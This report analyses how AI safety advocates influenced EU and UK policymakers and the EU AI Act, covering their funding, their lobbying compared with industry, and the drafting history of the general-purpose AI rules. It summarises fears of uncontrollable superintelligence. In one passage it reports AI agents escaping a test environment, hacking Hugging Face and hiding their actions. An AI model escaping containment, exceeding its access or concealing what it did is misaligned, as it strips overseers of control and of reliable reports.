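# How AI safety advocates have influenced European policymakers and media coverage of AI risk in the 2020s

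## Who are the AI safety advocates, and how can their influence be judged?

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that campaign mainly to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. In Europe they are a small set of think tanks, non-profits and protest groups. They have lobbied the European Union over the AI Act, its main law on the subject, since the European Commission proposed it in 2021. They have also briefed hundreds of politicians, courted journalists and drafted laws. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligent AI in both Britain and the United States. It is hard to determine how much of this the advocates caused, because new products, accidents, corporate lobbyists and politicians' own ambitions were also influencing the same governments.

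### What they fear and what they ask for

Advocates' largest fear is losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Such AI is hypothetical, and Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, notes that people still argue over whether it is possible. Advocates worry that if a company builds it and its goals differ from human ones, nobody will be able to correct it or switch it off, and it could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Here, "extinction risk" means that possibility, though many writers say "existential risk". Advocates also fear misuse, such as a criminal using a model to engineer a virus. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also warn of instability between states.

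Some prominent people share these fears. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* reproduces a one-sentence statement from 2023 that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the statement, as did the heads of leading AI companies.

AI safety advocates differ more in their demands than in their fears. The mildest demands are for outside testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and binding duties for the companies that make it. The Future of Life Institute (2023), an American non-profit, praised the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act for placing most responsibility on the builders of general-purpose systems. PauseAI (2024), a protest movement, wanted a treaty among all UN members and an international agency that would approve large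 training runs. It also wanted a ban on training general models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, until developers could guarantee safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, or if its makers expected it to outperform GPT-4. The industry has long since passed that threshold. ControlAI, a non-profit active mainly in Britain, wants states to ban superintelligence outright.

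These differences affect what counts as success. In January 2024, The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) urged governments and the European Parliament to pass the law. Two years later, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told members of the Parliament (MEPs) that the same law was never designed for the danger Fournes had come to discuss.

### The organisations

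Political scientists distinguish direct lobbying of policymakers from "outside lobbying", which works through public opinion. Most of the groups listed below do both. They are ordered roughly from insiders, who draft amendments and sit on committees, to campaigners, who mobilise the public.

- The Future Society has advised governments on AI since 2014 and works in the United States and Europe. Its executive director, Nicolas Moës, was active on the drafting of the AI Act and represents Belgium on committees that write AI standards, according to a biography from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.
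- Pour Demain is a think tank that writes recommendations for the EU on general-purpose AI. The co-lead of that work previously handled the AI Act from the other side of the table, in the secretariat of a European Parliament committee, as Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell* records.
- SaferAI, a French group, concentrates on risk management. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, describes it as an adviser to governments, state AI safety institutes and companies. It co-wrote the safety framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.
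- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works from Whitehall, London's government quarter, on extreme risks that include pandemics as well as AI. CLTR offers officials expertise and "extra hands". It credits some of its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and several of whose donors and members work on AI risk.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a veteran of the AI Act. Future of Life Institute staff maintain a reference website on the law, and they say they work closely with leading AI developers when they prepare their policy positions.
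- CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, began in Paris in March 2024. CeSIA teaches university courses, advises the French government on testing AI models and coaches YouTubers. One of the resulting videos passed three million views.
- ControlAI straddles the divide. ControlAI drafts bills and lobbies lawmakers, and it also seeks press coverage and runs public campaigns.
- The Existential Risk Observatory started in Amsterdam in May 2021 with the aim of changing public debate. It set itself an unusually concrete target, to raise the number of articles in major Dutch news outlets that mention existential risk by at least 25 per cent before the end of March 2022. Its director, Barten, has since moved into policy as well, with a proposal for a treaty.
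- PauseAI is the clearest outsider. It wants to build a worldwide public constituency large enough to force governments into a pause.

Insiders and campaigners often appear at the same events. When PauseAI presented its case to MEPs in Brussels in February 2026, FLI's head of European policy spoke at the same meeting, and around 100 protesters gathered outside afterwards.

Two neighbouring camps are easy to confuse with the advocates. One is digital-rights groups, which campaign mainly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of corporate power. Many in this camp think talk of extinction distracts from those harms. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network, coordinates a coalition of these groups on AI, and *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) thanks the coalition's members for their help. Digital-rights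 groups and safety advocates have often wanted the same thing from the law, though. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a digital-rights group, published its own recommendations for governing general-purpose AI. AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* carried the same basic demand from critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru, and had more than 50 signatories.

Chief executives of AI companies have signed warnings about extinction, and some have called for slower development. This report still counts the companies as industry rather than as safety advocates, because they sell AI systems and lobby over the rules for them.

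### How the laws get made

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, then each draft their own changes. In Parliament, a rapporteur steers the bill and negotiates on Parliament's behalf. Parliament, Council and Commission resolve the differences and settle the final text in a closed negotiation called a trilogue, and Parliament and Council must then both approve it. *Defining the Future* (2023) recounts that the last trilogue session on the AI Act opened on 6 December 2023 and that Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. The Council approved it on 21 May.

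Lobbyists can try to influence an EU law at every stage, including after the vote. *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* collects documents showing that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did so at nearly every stage of the AI Act. FLI commented on the Commission's white paper before a draft law existed, published a position paper in August 2021, and sent recommendations to the trilogue negotiators in July 2023. In November 2024, with the Act already in force, it was still giving feedback on the scientific panel that would help apply it.

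Three terms from the Act come up often. General-purpose AI (GPAI) is its name for models that can do many tasks, which earlier debates also called "foundation models". Systemic risk is the legal category for large-scale harm from the most capable of these models, and it triggers extra duties. The code of practice is a voluntary document that sets out how makers of GPAI models can meet their duties. Drafting began only after the Act had passed, so people who had lost arguments over the law could raise them again.

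In Britain, a bill's chances depend largely on who introduces it. A government bill normally has a Commons majority behind it and a claim on parliamentary time. A backbench bill comes from an MP without a government post and rarely becomes law unless ministers decide to help. On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it. The government refused, so the bill will probably fail.

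Backbenchers can also try to amend a government bill already before Parliament. In 2026, ControlAI advised on one such amendment, which would let ministers order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs backed it. That is a modest number, but an amendment to a government bill can have better prospects than a separate bill that ministers oppose.

### Four levels of influence

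*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants from a decision and the decision itself. Much of what lobbyists report as influence does not meet this demanding standard. It helps to separate four levels.

A group has access when policymakers hear it out, and meeting records, witness lists and photographs are enough to prove this. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, its account of the February 2026 meeting, quotes four sympathetic MEPs from a Parliament of 720. One of them, Brando Benifei, had been a rapporteur for the AI Act and already knew the subject. The meeting is good evidence that PauseAI had access, but only weak evidence that it had any further influence.

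Agenda influence means getting an issue discussed that would not otherwise have been. It is hard to show that the discussion would not have happened anyway. ControlAI (2026) reports that its coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers led to two debates in the House of Lords. Checking this would require knowing who requested the debates and whether those peers were interested in the issue before ControlAI contacted them. Some of the listed supporters already had a connection to the subject, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

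Influence on text means changing the words of a law or an official document. The evidence for it can be very good because drafts are dated. According to Segerie (2026), the CV of CeSIA's director, CeSIA's recommendations entered the final draft of the code of practice "verbatim". Anyone with the papers could test that by comparing CeSIA's submission with each draft. The wording should first appear in a draft written after CeSIA submitted it, and no other contributor should have proposed it earlier.

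The last level is outcome, a change in what governments or companies do. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, so the issue had reached the agenda of a party about to take power. Rough notes that the government had introduced no such law by October 2026. *When Does Government Listen to the Public?*, a study of American federal politics from 1971 to 2001, found a similar gap between agenda and outcome. Having more voluntary associations in a policy area strengthened the link between public priorities and the president's State of the Union address, but the researchers found no such effect at later stages of policymaking.

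### Why credit is hard to assign

Timing alone is weak evidence of influence, as Sobel's bill shows. The bill came in September, almost two years after ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians. It also followed a summer in which AI agents from an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. The briefings, the incident or both could explain why an MP acted then. Timing is more useful for ruling causes out. For example, ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so it cannot explain anything that legislators wrote in 2021.

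Dür reviews three better ways to judge influence, each with a weakness. Researchers can trace how a group's demands and meetings led to a decision, but lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps that are easy to mistake for a lack of influence. They can ask participants which groups mattered, but the answers measure reputation. Or they can compare the final decision with what each group wanted. This overstates the influence of any group whose wishes happened to match public opinion, and understates that of a group that worked to prevent something worse. A group that only keeps an existing clause in place against heavy opposition may have achieved a great deal.

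Participants' own accounts need particular care, because campaigners have members and donors to impress. The ControlAI report credits the group's work with 18 media publications and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, and it ends with an invitation to donors. Its figure that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign is probably accurate as a count, but politicians who accept a meeting about human extinction are unlikely to be a random sample. Opponents also have reasons to exaggerate a group's influence, since a story about a powerful lobby can provoke a backlash against it. Dür found that in EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists complained about each other's power. Groups sometimes play down their success to avoid alerting their opponents, and officials like to insist that nobody influenced them at all.

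Any claim that the advocates had influence therefore has to be weighed against several other explanations. The most obvious is the release of new products. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates governments' serious engagement with AI to the launch of ChatGPT, which let ordinary people, including politicians, use a powerful system themselves. Incidents can have a similar effect within a few days. After the escape of the OpenAI agents, the British government announced a new capability for responding to such events.

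Industry lobbying mostly works against AI safety advocates, so researchers have to account for it when judging the advocates' influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) revealed documents showing that large technology companies tried to keep general-purpose AI out of the AI Act. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by technology associations, attacked the proposed rules for foundation models on 27 November 2023, days before the final trilogue. But the industry may also have helped the advocates persuade policymakers. At PauseAI's meeting in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont said that the "wake-up call is coming from CEOs themselves".

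Finally, politicians have aims of their own. Palaskas, in *General-Purpose AI regulation*, studies how members of the European Parliament formed their preferences on general-purpose AI and argued for stronger obligations. A lobbyist who offers such members an amendment may be giving them something they already wanted. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, found that citizen groups generally do better than business in EU lawmaking, except where there is little conflict between interest groups or the Parliament's role is restricted. A win for safety advocates in the Parliament is therefore roughly what one would expect from any citizen group. A win in the Council, or in the drafting of the code of practice, would be stronger evidence that they made a difference.

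## Who pays for the advocacy, and how does it compare with industry lobbying?

A few people who made fortunes in technology have paid for much of the advocacy. The largest known gift came from cryptocurrency in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. Even so, the advocates' declared spending on lobbying in Brussels is tiny compared with the technology industry's.

### The donors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was among the first funders. Fortune (2020) reported that he helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He also gave to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and was an early backer of OpenAI. Most of these non-profits did research, not lobbying. Elon Musk's early money also went to research. FLI's *Finances*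 credits him with funding the first academic grant programme in AI safety, shortly after FLI's founding in 2014. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, has given FLI $1.9 million, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*.

The Future of Life Institute's revenue rose more than a thousandfold, from $482,479 in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. Most of the increase presumably came from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whom the institute calls its largest donor by far.

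The money is harder to follow after that. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* show current assets of only $1.7 million at the end of 2023. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show a $45.2 million grant from the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit that has FLI's executive director on its board. That grant made up 99 per cent of FLI's revenue. The likeliest explanation is that FLI moved much of Buterin's gift into related foundations, which now pay it out. If so, a single donation from 2021 still funds nearly everything FLI does.

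FLI says that the gift serves partly as an endowment and guarantees its independence. It also says that Buterin has no role in its decisions, and that it takes no money from Big Tech or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. It names one donor as an exception, Tallinn, who has sat on its board since the beginning. This makes it hard to call FLI a front for industry. But an organisation with an endowment also doesn't need to persuade the public to fund it. FLI raised $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and spent $17 million, so its budget doesn't indicate how many people agree with it.

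In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), FLI described its field as underfunded and saw room to expand its grantmaking. Its spending rose to $46.2 million in 2025, and its grants to other organisations roughly tripled to $26.7 million. FLI also spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than on its own payroll.

Some of FLI's grants go to other groups that lobby in Brussels. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of that think tank's entry in the EU's lobby register, gives its 2023 budget as about €2 million. Five donors supplied 96 per cent of it, including DALHAP Investments (€750,000) and FLI (€365,000, under a fifth of the budget). So when FLI and The Future Society ask for the same amendment, an official hears from two organisations, one of which partly funds the other. FLI's contribution is too small to make The Future Society its mouthpiece, but it is a reason not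 to count every group as a separate source of pressure.

### Brussels: 340 to 1, or 4 to 1

FLI puts its spending on EU advocacy at €446,619 for 2024, including salaries and fees to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* traces this figure to a free-text box in FLI's entry in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of Brussels lobbyists. The entry lists six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time staff. EU advocacy took just under 3 per cent of FLI's 2024 budget.

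The industry totals come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying and add up what companies declare in the same register. Digital companies' declared lobbying spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). Meta spent the most, at €10 million, which is 22 times FLI's figure (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025). The number of full-time technology lobbyists also rose, from 699 in 2023 to 890 (Digital Watch, *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*).

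LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a newer, lower figure of €73 million for technology because it covers only the 23 biggest spenders, those declaring at least €1 million each. Spending by the sector's biggest lobbyists has risen by 58 per cent since 2020.

The ratio between the two sides depends heavily on what one counts.

| What is compared | Technology industry | Safety advocates | Ratio |
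|---|---|---|---|
| Declared EU lobbying | €151m | FLI, €0.447m | about 340 to 1 |
| The same, biggest industry spenders only | €73m | FLI, €0.447m | about 160 to 1 |
| The same, if a tenth of industry's €151m concerned AI | €15.1m | FLI, €0.447m | about 34 to 1 |
| Full-time lobbyists | 890 | FLI and The Future Society, 5.25 | about 170 to 1 |
| Industry's EU lobbying against FLI's entire worldwide spending in 2025 | €151m | about €39m | about 4 to 1 |

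The first row is the most like-for-like comparison the register allows, but it still exaggerates the gap on AI because technology companies also lobby on competition, privacy and online platforms. The guess that a tenth of their lobbying spending goes to AI is deliberately low, since AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). The companies also don't spend all their money opposing the advocates. Rojas (2026) notes in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* that Anthropic has built its message in Washington around AI safety and tighter regulation. FLI is also only one advocate. Adding The Future Society's entire 2023 budget, as if it had all gone to EU lobbying, would reduce the 340 to 1 ratio to about 60 to 1.

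The last row shows a mistake that is easy to make when using the register. Since September 2021, organisations that call themselves non-commercial have entered their total budget and main funders instead of a lobbying budget, which is why FLI's €446,619 appears in a free-text box. Comparing the headline numbers for FLI and Google therefore means comparing FLI's worldwide spending on grants, podcasts and salaries with Google's spending on lobbying in Brussels. Transparency International's EU office warns in Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* that such comparisons are misleading.

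The register is also voluntary, and companies declare their spending in ranges, of which LobbyControl uses the lower end. The declarations can be too low or too high. After the campaigners complained in 2025, the register's staff found that nine corporate lobbies, across all sectors, had substantially under-reported their spending. But the corrections that followed added only €2.5 million and removed about €45 million of overstated or mistaken spending.

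Some influence does not appear in the register as lobbying. Social Europe's *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* describes technology companies funding think tanks and associations of small businesses and start-ups, often without disclosing the link. The political scientist Charles Thibout told Rojas that executives cultivate friendships with politicians to gain "privileged channels", and cited President Macron's closeness to Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French AI company Mistral.

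National capitals have separate rules, and the figures there can be even less informative. FLI's entry in the German register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) lists lobbying costs of €0 for 2025 and lobbying staff of 0.00, but it also names three people who lobby for FLI and describes direct meetings with members of the Bundestag.

The companies are also far ahead in meetings with policymakers. Andersen (2026), in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, reports a Financial Times count of meetings with EU policymakers since the 2024 European election: 302 for Google and its subsidiaries, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon. No European company had as many. According to figures that LobbyControl quotes, non-governmental organisations of all kinds, including environmental and consumer groups, had 16 per cent of meetings with commissioners' cabinets (their personal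 staffs) under the current Commission, down from 22 per cent under the previous one.

### London: who gets to see ministers

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's spending figures, but ministers publish records of their meetings. lgonza and a co-author, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed these records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry or pro-AI bodies across all departments, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, had 314 meetings with industry or pro-AI bodies and none with ControlAI.

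The post also reports that industry voices outnumbered all others at that department by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry voices combined had 28. These figures don't quite match, because 28 meetings at 8.7 to 1 would imply about 244 with industry, not 314. Some meetings may have been classified differently for the two counts.

Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI commented on the draft, and the post recommends giving ControlAI more money. A story about a small team facing many lobbyists helps make the case for that funding. The authors disclose all of this, and the underlying records are public, so a sceptic could redo the count.

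The comparison with Google is a bigger problem than the authors' loyalties. ControlAI's three or so British policy advisers concentrate on backbench MPs and peers rather than ministers. MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet, so nobody can say how many of them Google saw in the same months. Ministers also have many reasons to meet Google that have nothing to do with extinction risk, such as investment and public contracts. The authors concede that the comparison isn't like for like, but their count does show that ControlAI had almost no direct access to the people who decide whether the government will introduce its own bill.

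### Investing in people

Lobbying budgets also leave out money spent on helping people into policy careers. The Talos Fellowship, for example, trains people for work in European AI policy and arranges placements at think tanks. The idea is that someone who understands the risks can do more working inside an institution than a lobbyist can by visiting it. Insiders write first drafts and suggest whom to consult. But they also answer to employers with other priorities, so a placement shows that a scheme has access but is weak evidence that the fellow changed anything.

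People already move between the advocacy groups and the institutions without a fellowship, as Pour Demain's recruit from a European Parliament secretariat did. Industry recruits from public bodies on a much larger scale. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) cites a Corporate Europe Observatory finding that three-quarters of Google's and Meta's EU lobbyists had previously worked for a public body at EU or national level. The companies mostly hire people who already know how government works, whereas fellowships try to bring in newcomers.

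### What got the advocates through the door?

Advocates have had more access in Brussels than one would expect from their spending. The Future Society, with the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists, had five meetings about the AI Act with members of commissioners' cabinets between October 2023 and June 2024, including two in the fortnight before the final trilogue. Four of the five were with the same official, Werner Stengg. That suggests Stengg found the conversations useful, although Stengg may simply have been handling the file. These records don't cover meetings with more junior staff, who do much of the drafting.

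Expertise partly explains the advocates' influence, and FLI's reference website on the AI Act demonstrates that expertise. The advocates stood out because they knew about frontier AI and had no product to sell. Technical knowledge alone can't have set them apart, since the companies know far more about their own models than any think tank does. Few others combined that knowledge with independence from the companies, so an official who wanted a second opinion on what Google or OpenAI had just said had few people to ask.

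Scarce expertise only helps advocates reach people who want another source of advice. A backbench MP has no department to provide it, and an MEP negotiating against national governments may be looking for arguments. British technology ministers could ask civil servants and the government's own AI Security Institute, which may be one reason ControlAI failed to reach them. On this evidence, expertise in a field with few rivals explains the advocates' access better than money does.

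Money still mattered, mostly because it let advocates stay involved. FLI commented on the Commission's white paper in 2020, when its annual revenue was under half a million dollars, but anybody could answer that consultation. Following one law from proposal to approval took three years, and the code of practice took longer still. Few non-profits can pay several people to do that, but Buterin's gift let FLI do it and help The Future Society do the same. Beyond that point, an extra million may not buy much more access, though the technology companies seem to think otherwise, since their declared spending has risen in each of Corporate Europe Observatory's counts since 2021.

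## How did general-purpose AI get into the EU AI Act before ChatGPT?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI. On 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the EU's governments agreed that the act should cover general-purpose AI, but they put off deciding what its makers would have to do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had been lobbying for its inclusion since the summer of 2021. FLI had some unexpected allies, while Google, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it.

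### A law built on intended use

The Commission sorted AI systems by their intended use. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and to put strict duties on a list of "high-risk" uses in areas like policing, education and hiring. Everything else would face light rules or none. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* compares this design to traditional EU product law, which assumes a product has a single, well-defined purpose. Software that detects skin cancer fits that assumption. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI launched in 2020, could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple programs, so it had no obvious place on the list.

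At first the Commission didn't see this as a gap. It thought the law needed no definition of general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. That view had some logic, because the law would still cover dangerous uses of a general model. But the duties would fall on the company that chose the use, which might know very little about the model.

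Under the proposal, as Mozilla (2022) pointed out, a firm that adapted a general model to a specific purpose would take on all the obligations. For example, a ten-person firm in Lyon might buy access to a general text model from a large American company and turn it into a tool that ranks job applicants. The American company would have had no obligations. Because hiring was on the high-risk list, the Lyon firm would have had to show, among other things, that the training data were complete and free of errors, though it would never have seen the data. Governments in the Council doubted that anyone could meet that standard in most cases.

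The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) proposed an alternative in three new articles. The American company would have had to meet the high-risk rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk rules "to the fullest extent possible". It would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse, give its customers safety information, and register the model in an EU database. An outside assessor would have checked all this before the model went on sale. The Lyon firm would still have been responsible for its hiring tool, but it would have built the tool on a model the assessor had already checked.

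FLI's explanatory note makes clear that it wanted both companies to count as providers. But its third article ended by making the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply", and those were the conditions under which a firm like the one in Lyon took over as provider. A lawyer for the American company could have argued that this sentence freed it from a provider's obligations.

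### Two people in Brussels

FLI hired Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, in May 2021 to lead its European work. Eight months later the team was still only Brakel and a researcher, Risto Uuk. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session for effective altruists, Brakel and Uuk (2022) said they had approached the governments of Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other countries. They added that France was chairing the Council and that Czechia and Sweden would follow.

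FLI had published its position paper on 4 August 2021, fifteen weeks after the Commission's proposal. The paper warned that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", according to excerpts in *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, an annotated summary. FLI therefore wanted the law to require an assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses.

Brakel and Uuk told the effective altruists that one of their two priorities was to reduce the "(existential) risk" from increasingly powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute made a different case to legislators. Its 2022 paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, never mentions extinction. The harms it cites include a model's anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that encouraged suicide. The paper also warns that small European firms would carry the burden for systems built almost entirely by American and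 Chinese multinationals, and that Europe could fall behind the United States and China.

Politico's November 2022 profile of FLI, headlined "Stop the killer robots!", noted this appeal to fears of foreign dominance. According to NEWS.am's account of the profile, Politico found wide agreement that FLI had been effective, though some people worried that it distracted from more pressing problems. Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss, described FLI as fairly pragmatic and credited it with legal and technical expertise, but thought it sometimes worried too much about technology.

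Brakel and Uuk explained FLI's choice of arguments openly on the forum. They wrote that many European policymakers didn't take the long-term risks seriously, but that people who cared about discrimination had their own reasons to worry about general models. The same duties could address both concerns. FLI was therefore putting general-purpose AI on the legislative agenda in these years, not extinction.

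### From exemption to postponed duties

The first draft of the Act to mention general-purpose AI did the opposite of what FLI wanted. EU governments take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the chair writes the compromise drafts. On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, which then held the chair, added an Article 52a in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The article treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one triggered none of the Act's requirements.

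The Council of the European Union had explained its reasoning in a progress report a week earlier. It said that a company that makes a general system may have little or no influence over whether somebody else's product complies, so whoever gives the system a purpose should count as the provider. The presidency drew on written comments from 18 governments but didn't record which had asked for the article. For the Lyon firm, the only change was that the American company's exemption was now explicit.

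Slovenia had nevertheless defined general-purpose AI and given it its own article, and other governments and MEPs began to propose changes to both. On 13 May 2022, the French presidency deleted that article, 52a, and wrote three new ones, 4a to 4c, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The Act would now cover general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", and their makers would have some of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Makers would check their own compliance, without the outside assessor that FLI had asked for.

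By June, the French draft also exempted any company that ruled out every high-risk use in its instructions, unless the company had sufficient reason to expect misuse. So the American company could have avoided the duties by forbidding its customers to use the model for hiring or any other high-risk purpose.

The minutes of a Council meeting on 17 May show that the French move split the governments. Some welcomed it, and others insisted that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation". The Commission had changed its mind by then and supported including it.

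Czechia took over the Council presidency in July 2022. Its third draft (Council of the European Union, 2022) kept a separate title for general-purpose AI and adjusted the requirements to suit such systems. The final Council text left the Commission to decide later, after a consultation and an impact assessment, how the high-risk rules should apply to them. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* (2022) dates the agreement to 18 November, and ministers formally adopted it in December. Corporate Europe Observatory expected the delay to last at least a year and a half.

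Observers disagreed about who had won. Politico's profile, from the same month, described Google and Microsoft as having lost their arguments with FLI. Three months later, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies' lobbying had produced "the desired results". Both were partly right. The governments had abandoned the principle that makers of general models were exempt, which was a defeat for the companies, but no company would have a new duty until the Commission acted. MEPs were no further along in early 2023. They had set general-purpose AI aside in their working draft, with a margin note that they would treat it separately.

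### The ban on manipulative AI

FLI's other campaign in these years concerned manipulation. The Commission proposed to ban AI that used "subliminal techniques" to distort a person's behaviour in a way that caused physical or psychological harm. Brakel thought the word "subliminal" would create loopholes. FLI cited internal Facebook research from 2018, which attributed 64 per cent of people's decisions to join extremist groups to the site's automated recommendations. Those recommendations were not subliminal, and nobody at Facebook had designed them to radicalise people.

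FLI suggested dropping the word "subliminal" and any test of intent, and adding significant harm to society to the harms covered. Its example was Cambridge Analytica's targeting of voters in the Brexit referendum. This was a poor example because Britain's data protection regulator had concluded in 2020 that the company played no real part in the campaign.

FLI's proposed wording was also too broad. It would have banned any system that "significantly materially distorts" behaviour *or* causes significant harm. Read literally, this might cover a fitness app that gets people to exercise more, and it would cover harm that involved no manipulation.

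By November 2022 FLI had an important ally in Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, who was pushing for a more comprehensive ban. The Act passed in 2024 goes further than the proposal by adding "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to subliminal ones and covering systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. In March 2022 FLI had warned against Voss's suggestion to limit the ban to systems with a harmful objective, so the wording on effect is close to what it wanted. The ban leaves out harm to society as a whole.

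### The companies' case

Google's main complaint to the Commission was that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to the makers of general-purpose models. In a July 2022 paper, it argued that such models were not high-risk in themselves and that their makers would find some of the rules difficult or impossible to follow. Microsoft co-signed an industry letter that made a similar point. According to TIME, the signatories saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI, because makers cannot guess everything that customers will build.

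Like FLI, the companies appealed to fear of foreign rivals. Within days of the Commission's proposal, Microsoft asked for a meeting about where the Act would leave Europe compared with the United States and "especially China". The American government joined them in September 2022, when it sent the Czech presidency a paper which argued that full risk-management duties for every maker of general-purpose AI would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible.

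Both sides claimed to be protecting small firms. BSA, a software lobby that Microsoft founded in 1988, promoted a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals, saying they would hurt developers "large and small". Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies had asked some of its members to sign the letter. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms in carrying the whole burden. Its position is useful support for FLI's economic argument because the alliance had no stake in the debate about extinction. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, did sign.

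OpenAI's role remained unknown until the following year. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to show that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and that the company sent officials a seven-page paper in September. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although people could use it in high-risk ways.

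OpenAI's paper also made a good objection to the French exemption. A company would lose the exemption if it had reason to expect misuse, which gave companies an incentive not to look for it. OpenAI wanted to exempt companies that forbade high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps to prevent it. This would have fixed the incentive, but it would also have suited OpenAI, which said it already took such precautions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

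OpenAI also lobbied against a proposal in the Parliament. A draft report there in April 2022 proposed to treat AI as high-risk if it wrote text that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI asked officials to drop the idea, and the version that MEPs approved in June 2023 did not include it. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of EDRi. But Google and Microsoft also opposed high-risk status for general models, so the match between OpenAI's request and the final wording is no stronger evidence of OpenAI's influence than a similar match would be of FLI's.

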